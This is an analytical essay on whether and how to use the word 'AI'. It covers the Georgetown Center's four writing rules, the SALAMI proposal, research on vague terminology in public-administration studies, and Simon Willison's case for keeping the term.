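In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* won a Pulitzer Prize for an investigation that used AI. Krichel explains that the paper used machine learning to analyse 41,000 of Elon Musk's interactions on X, his social network, and map how his politics had changed. Someone who hears only that the investigation used AI might suppose that a chatbot wrote part of it. The same spring the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* published a list of recommended books, produced with generative AI, that included books that did not exist.

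"Made with AI" would be accurate for both the sorted posts and the book list, but it would leave out what could have gone wrong, which readers most need to know. Software that sorts existing posts can put one in the wrong group, but Musk still made every post, and a reporter can look it up. If reporters check 400 of the 41,000 posts by hand and find 20 in the wrong group, they can estimate that about 5%, or roughly 2,000, are wrong and judge whether that matters for a trend over several years. A text generator can list a book that doesn't exist, and even one invented book is unacceptable, so an editor has to look up every title.

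Neither of Kaiser's terms, "generative AI" and "AGI", fits the *Journal*'s analysis. "Machine learning" is closer, but it also covers chatbots. The clearest description is a sentence about what the software did, such as "the paper used software to sort 41,000 of Musk's interactions on X".

### Georgetown's four rules

In March 2022 the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University's law school announced that it would stop using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" in its work. Its director, Tucker (2022), argued in *Artifice and Intelligence* that the terms replace descriptions that would let ordinary people understand the technology, and that they mostly serve to "obfuscate, alienate, and glamorize". She cites 2021 research by the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people understand public issues. The Center concluded from this research that members of the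 public don't know what AI is and assume it is smarter than they are.

Tucker also cites Alan Turing, who predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object. She believes this came true because technology companies sold their products in those terms, not because computers had become more like minds. She added that no computer was close to being reliably mistaken for a person, a claim that has not held up well. In August 2025 *Wired* and *Business Insider* removed features by a "Margaux Blanchard", which their editors had taken for a person's work, over concerns that they were probably AI-generated.

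The Center adopted four rules to replace the banned words:

| Rule | Instead of | The Center might write |
|---|---|---|
| Say how the technology works | "Face recognition uses artificial intelligence" | Companies train algorithms on huge amounts of data to match pictures of faces |
| Admit what outsiders can't find out | "Employers are using AI to analyze workers' emotions" | Employers use software advertised as labelling emotions, and its sellers keep the method secret |
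| Name the companies | "States use AI" to check who is applying for unemployment benefits | States have hired ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching program Rekognition |
| Give people the active role | "Machine learning" | "Machine training" |

The rules about secrecy and company names are the most useful. A worker learns that nobody outside the company can check the emotion software, and someone wrongly refused benefits learns whom to complain to. But a writer could add those facts and still say "AI", so the improvement comes from the extra information, not from avoiding the word. Tucker's full sentence about ID.me is also twice as long as the one it replaces, and its 26 words would fit in a report but not in a headline.

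The rule about how technology works matters most to people who buy or regulate it. Brookings gives the example of a government contract for software that can "see an apple". A contract would be more useful if it stated the lighting and image quality, how often the software has to be right, and how many errors the buyer will accept, because the buyer could then test whether the software meets those requirements.

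Giving up the term "machine learning" seems a mistake. The term is slightly misleading, as Tucker says, but it marks the difference between a credit score derived from past loans and a program like Spain's BOSCO, whose rules people wrote. "Machine training" marks the same difference, but hardly anyone would recognise it.

### SALAMI

In November 2019, Stefano Quintarelli, whom Enge's *Is this SALAMI Intelligent?* describes as a former member of the Italian parliament, made the less solemn proposal of replacing "AI" with "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", or SALAMI. An essay on renaming AI from IAI, a philosophy website, says he wanted to escape the "implicit bias" in the name, and that Bender has encouraged people to use SALAMI. On an Italian mailing list, Giacomo (2019) replied that "learning" was still too human a word and suggested "Systems Aiming to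 Likely Approximations through Mechanical Inferences", which has the same acronym.

Replacing "AI" with "SALAMI" works as a test of claims about the technology. "SALAMI sorted 41,000 posts" still makes sense, but "SALAMI is ready to run the welfare office" sounds ridiculous, and a reader may start asking which program the speaker means and what it has done so far. However, the name also makes true statements sound ridiculous, such as "SALAMI translates as well as some professionals", which is a fair summary of the 2025 machine translation competition for several languages. Because the name makes every claim about the technology sound weak, it can't separate the weak claims from the strong ones.

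It is also an umbrella term that covers both spam filters and chatbots, so using it in place of "AI" changes what the word suggests but not how much it covers. The same is true of "applied statistics", which would also cover a sales forecast in a spreadsheet. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang prefers that term, according to IAI. He likes to repeat a Twitter exchange, quoted by Willison (2023), in which one person asks what artificial intelligence is and another answers, "A poor choice of words in 1954". The proposal that introduced the term dates from 1955.

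Some specialists object mainly to what the word suggests. Slashdot's *Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says* quotes Michael Jordan's complaint that people talk as if computers contained intelligent thought that was competing with humans. A new name might help for a while, but whether the effect lasted would depend on what people saw the machines do.

Bender offers no replacement in her 2026 encyclopedia article, and declines to define the term. She argues that a discussion of AI risks incoherence without a working definition for its purpose, and that definitions work only when they focus on the specific technologies under discussion. She also thinks the word hides the people who do the work. She cites an estimate from the research firm Cognilytica that about 80% of the effort in building a machine-learning product is work on data, such as labelling examples. Much of this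 work is badly paid. Tucker's fourth rule also aims to keep people in the sentence. Bender does accept one ordinary use of the term, as the name of a research field.

### A criticism that fits faces but not voices

The fullest argument for dropping the word comes from Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*. They surveyed the software that armed forces use, from document search and maintenance planning to weapons, and examined which of the usual objections to "AI" applied to each kind. They found that objections to one kind often don't apply to another, even within a single organisation.

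One of their comparisons is between face matching and speech analysis. A face-matching program compares a photograph with a large collection and returns the most similar faces. The AP's entry notes that some of these systems work better for some demographic groups than for others. A critic who knows this might argue that because AI is biased about how people look, and the agency's speech software is AI, the agency should check that software for the same bias.

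The speech software turns recordings into text, translates them and picks out words of interest. It doesn't process pictures, so a clean result for face matching would not show whether it works. Wood and colleagues point out that dialect can cause errors. An expression that is harmless in one region may sound suspicious to people from elsewhere, and a poorly trained program can flag it. To find that fault, testers need to run the program on recordings from the region and have someone who speaks the dialect check the results.

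Wood and colleagues are right that the objection about looks doesn't transfer, but a more general version does. People who share a dialect often share an ethnic background, so both programs could make most of their mistakes about the same group because their developers had too few good examples from it. Someone who writes only about face matching could miss that. The criticism should be aimed at "software that learns from examples", which is broader than "face recognition" and narrower than "AI".

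Their examples of LLMs raise a different difficulty, because the danger of invented text depends on what the LLM is used for. GAMECHANGER helps staff at the US Defense Department search policies that together are more than 100 times as long as *War and Peace*. It uses an LLM mostly to find documents, so staff can read the originals and invented text is much less of a danger. Other products use LLMs to write reports and answer questions, where invented text matters a great deal. One supplier says its chatbot can't make things up because it works from validated documents, but Wood and colleagues don't believe this.

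Proposals to stop saying "AI" would replace it with terms such as "large language model" and "computer vision system". Naming the technology helps in writing about faces and voices, but for LLMs a writer also has to say what people use the output for. GAMECHANGER and the report-writing products both contain LLMs, for example, yet the objection that LLMs invent text applies very differently to each.

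They still use the word "AI" themselves. They begin by defining it, since they need a definition to decide what to survey, and they write about "AI-enabled" systems throughout. Their definition covers systems that "learn from data", though they later describe classical rule-based programs as a kind of AI. However, they ask people to remove "AI" from debates only as far as possible.

### What vague terms do to research

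*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) measures how much trouble the general word "AI" causes in public administration research. It examines 91 of the most cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025. It sorts software into five types, chosen so that each has different consequences for matters such as transparency and the right to contest a decision.

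| Type | Example | How an outsider could look for mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | Florida's system for deciding benefits claims | Read the rules |
| Glass-box (learned, but experts can read it) | A Pennsylvania county's risk score for child neglect | Inspect the weight of each factor |
| Black-box (learned, and experts can't read it) | Amazon's abandoned résumé screener | Test many cases and compare the results |
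| General-purpose | New York City's chatbot for business owners | Test it on the local task, though another company trained the model |
| Agentic | Estonia's planned network of government assistants | Monitor it while it acts |

Of the 91 papers, 50 (55%) didn't give enough detail to tell which type they had studied. In 31%, the introduction discussed one type but the study examined another, for example by opening with the dangers of opaque risk scores and then examining a program that applies fixed rules. In 41%, the conclusion was broader than the evidence. These rates didn't change significantly over the seven years, and none of the papers studied an agentic system.

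Rystrøm and colleagues call generic terms the "single biggest driver" of the imprecision. A finding that officials can't explain "AI" decisions may be true of a neural network but false of a benefits calculator whose rules anyone can print out, and a lawmaker who reads only the conclusion can't tell which kind of system it refers to.

The percentages need careful reading because the researchers marked a paper as mischaracterising or overgeneralising if it contained a single such claim, which is a strict standard for a long article. But a second reviewer, who kept 128 of the 148 claims marked at the first reading, could only remove marks and not add them, so some errors probably went uncounted. The researchers also judged the papers by their own five types, so an author who had no reason to separate glass-box from black-box systems would count as vague.

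Banning "AI" would leave other confusing terms in use, including "machine learning", "algorithmic decision-making" and "chatbot". Ten years ago a chatbot was usually a fixed tree of questions and answers, and now it is usually an LLM, so a study of "chatbots" from 2020 may have little relevance to today's. In an abstract reproduced in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni argue that narrow terms such as "language model", "agent" and "hallucination" each combine a technical definition with a looser, more human meaning.

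Rystrøm and colleagues don't want to ban the term "AI" either. They accept a broad term when the writer defines it and the claim holds for everything it covers. An experiment on how people react to the label has to use the label. They also warn against too much detail, since a public servant reading a risk score gains nothing from knowing which of two similar black-box methods produced it. Their test is whether the difference changes anything for the people affected.

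### The case for keeping the word

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about LLMs, tried to avoid saying "AI". *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence* (Willison, 2024) explains why he gave up trying. Most people didn't know what "LLM" meant, so he had to define it at the start of every article. The term was also becoming less accurate as the models learned to handle images, and "large multimodal model", which some people had started using instead, needed explaining too. He agreed that people who expect a robot from a film will trust these systems too much, but he didn't think that refusing to say "AI" would prevent this.

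Willison suggested telling readers that ChatGPT "isn't AGI, like in the movies". In January 2024 he thought nobody could dispute that. The suggestion is much weaker now, because the strongest models of late 2026 at least arguably meet the AP's description of AGI, which is based on doing as well as people at a wide variety of tasks.

Willison had written that objecting to the term wasn't a helpful contribution, which annoyed people who had good reasons for objecting. Two days later, he apologised in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence* (Willison, 2024). He said that there were many good arguments against the term, and that he had given in to "the larger cultural momentum" but was wrong to imply that others should do the same. His position is a personal choice to spend his time explaining the technology instead of correcting its name.

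His first post also includes the strongest reply to it, from the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz. Lefkowitz says that many marketers and executives use "AI" *because* people confuse it with the science-fiction kind, which leads investors to expect huge profits and customers to expect their problems to go away. But he thinks much of the deception is unintentional, because a small company in an industry that everyone calls AI has little to gain from insisting on "machine learning". That suggests individuals won't change much by avoiding the term, whoever is right about it.

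Almost everyone has heard of "AI", but Willison's claim that it is already widely understood is doubtful. The surveys show that people have quite different software in mind, and Willison reports a reader's remark that the term means one thing to researchers and another to people who know only ChatGPT.

A misleading term can still be useful. Dahlgren points out in *AI is not AI is not AI* that atoms are divisible, though the Greek word means "indivisible", and that Hubble's constant isn't constant. Physicists manage because everyone who uses "atom" seriously learns what it refers to. People outside the field have no such training with "AI", and sellers have a reason to keep the confusion going.

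The need for a general word is harder to avoid. Universities have departments of AI, and "machine learning" would leave out the rule-based half of the field's history. Wood and colleagues quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who compares AI to electricity because it has many uses and isn't a single device. The comparison partly supports their case, since few people ask whether electricity is ethical. But there is little demand to abolish the word "electricity", and people who plan power stations would struggle without it.

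### When one model does many jobs

Bender argues against the word "AI" partly because, she says, protein folding, chess, translation and conversation are done by separate systems, each built for its purpose.

The claim was already out of date for translation and conversation when she wrote it, because general-purpose models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro do both, and also correct spelling and write software.

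A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. The chain folds into a shape, and a drug designer may want a shape that sticks to a particular target, such as a molecule on the surface of a virus. Specialised biology models are usually used to design such proteins. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its general-purpose models can design them with reasoning and code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*.

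However, specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the result doesn't show one model replacing all the others. It looks more like a general model directing a project and using specialised tools. The same arrangement would work for chess, where a small dedicated program already beats every grandmaster and an agent that needs a good move can run that program.

Bender discusses three senses of generality. A system can work on new examples of its own task, as a spam filter does with new mail. One learning method can serve many tasks, though each system trained with it remains specialised. Some researchers also hope for a method that learns as flexibly as a person, a hope she regards as harmful to science. An LLM doesn't fit neatly into any of these. Rystrøm and colleagues give a better description, in which developers train a model on a general task and users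 then adapt it to many jobs, often just by giving instructions.

She could answer that an LLM is purpose-built too, and that its purpose is to continue text. Menus, programs and protein sequences can all be written as text. But someone buying software would expect a "purpose-built" translation tool only to translate, and an LLM can answer a message it was supposed to translate.

Most of her list still holds. Face matching, recommendations and credit scoring are often separate systems, and a general model's success in translation is no evidence of how well they work. Her warning against borrowed reputations also applies within a single model, since one that is good at conversation may still get labour law wrong. New York City's chatbot for business owners ran on general-purpose models that were good at many things, but it wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers'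 tips. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, the city hadn't tested it enough on the local rules.

General-purpose models strengthen the argument for a broad word in one respect. A spam filter already has an exact name, so calling it AI adds only prestige. A product that translates, corrects spelling, writes programs and helps design proteins has no single job to be named after, and "AI" describes it about as well as any short phrase could. People can therefore stop calling older, single-purpose tools AI more easily than they can the newest and most capable systems.

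Naming the type of AI isn't always enough to explain how it was used. "The city used an LLM" is more specific than "the city used AI", but it would be equally true if clerks had used one to correct punctuation. Readers learn what happened from "The city let a chatbot give business owners legal advice without testing it properly", and they would learn just as much if it said "AI chatbot".
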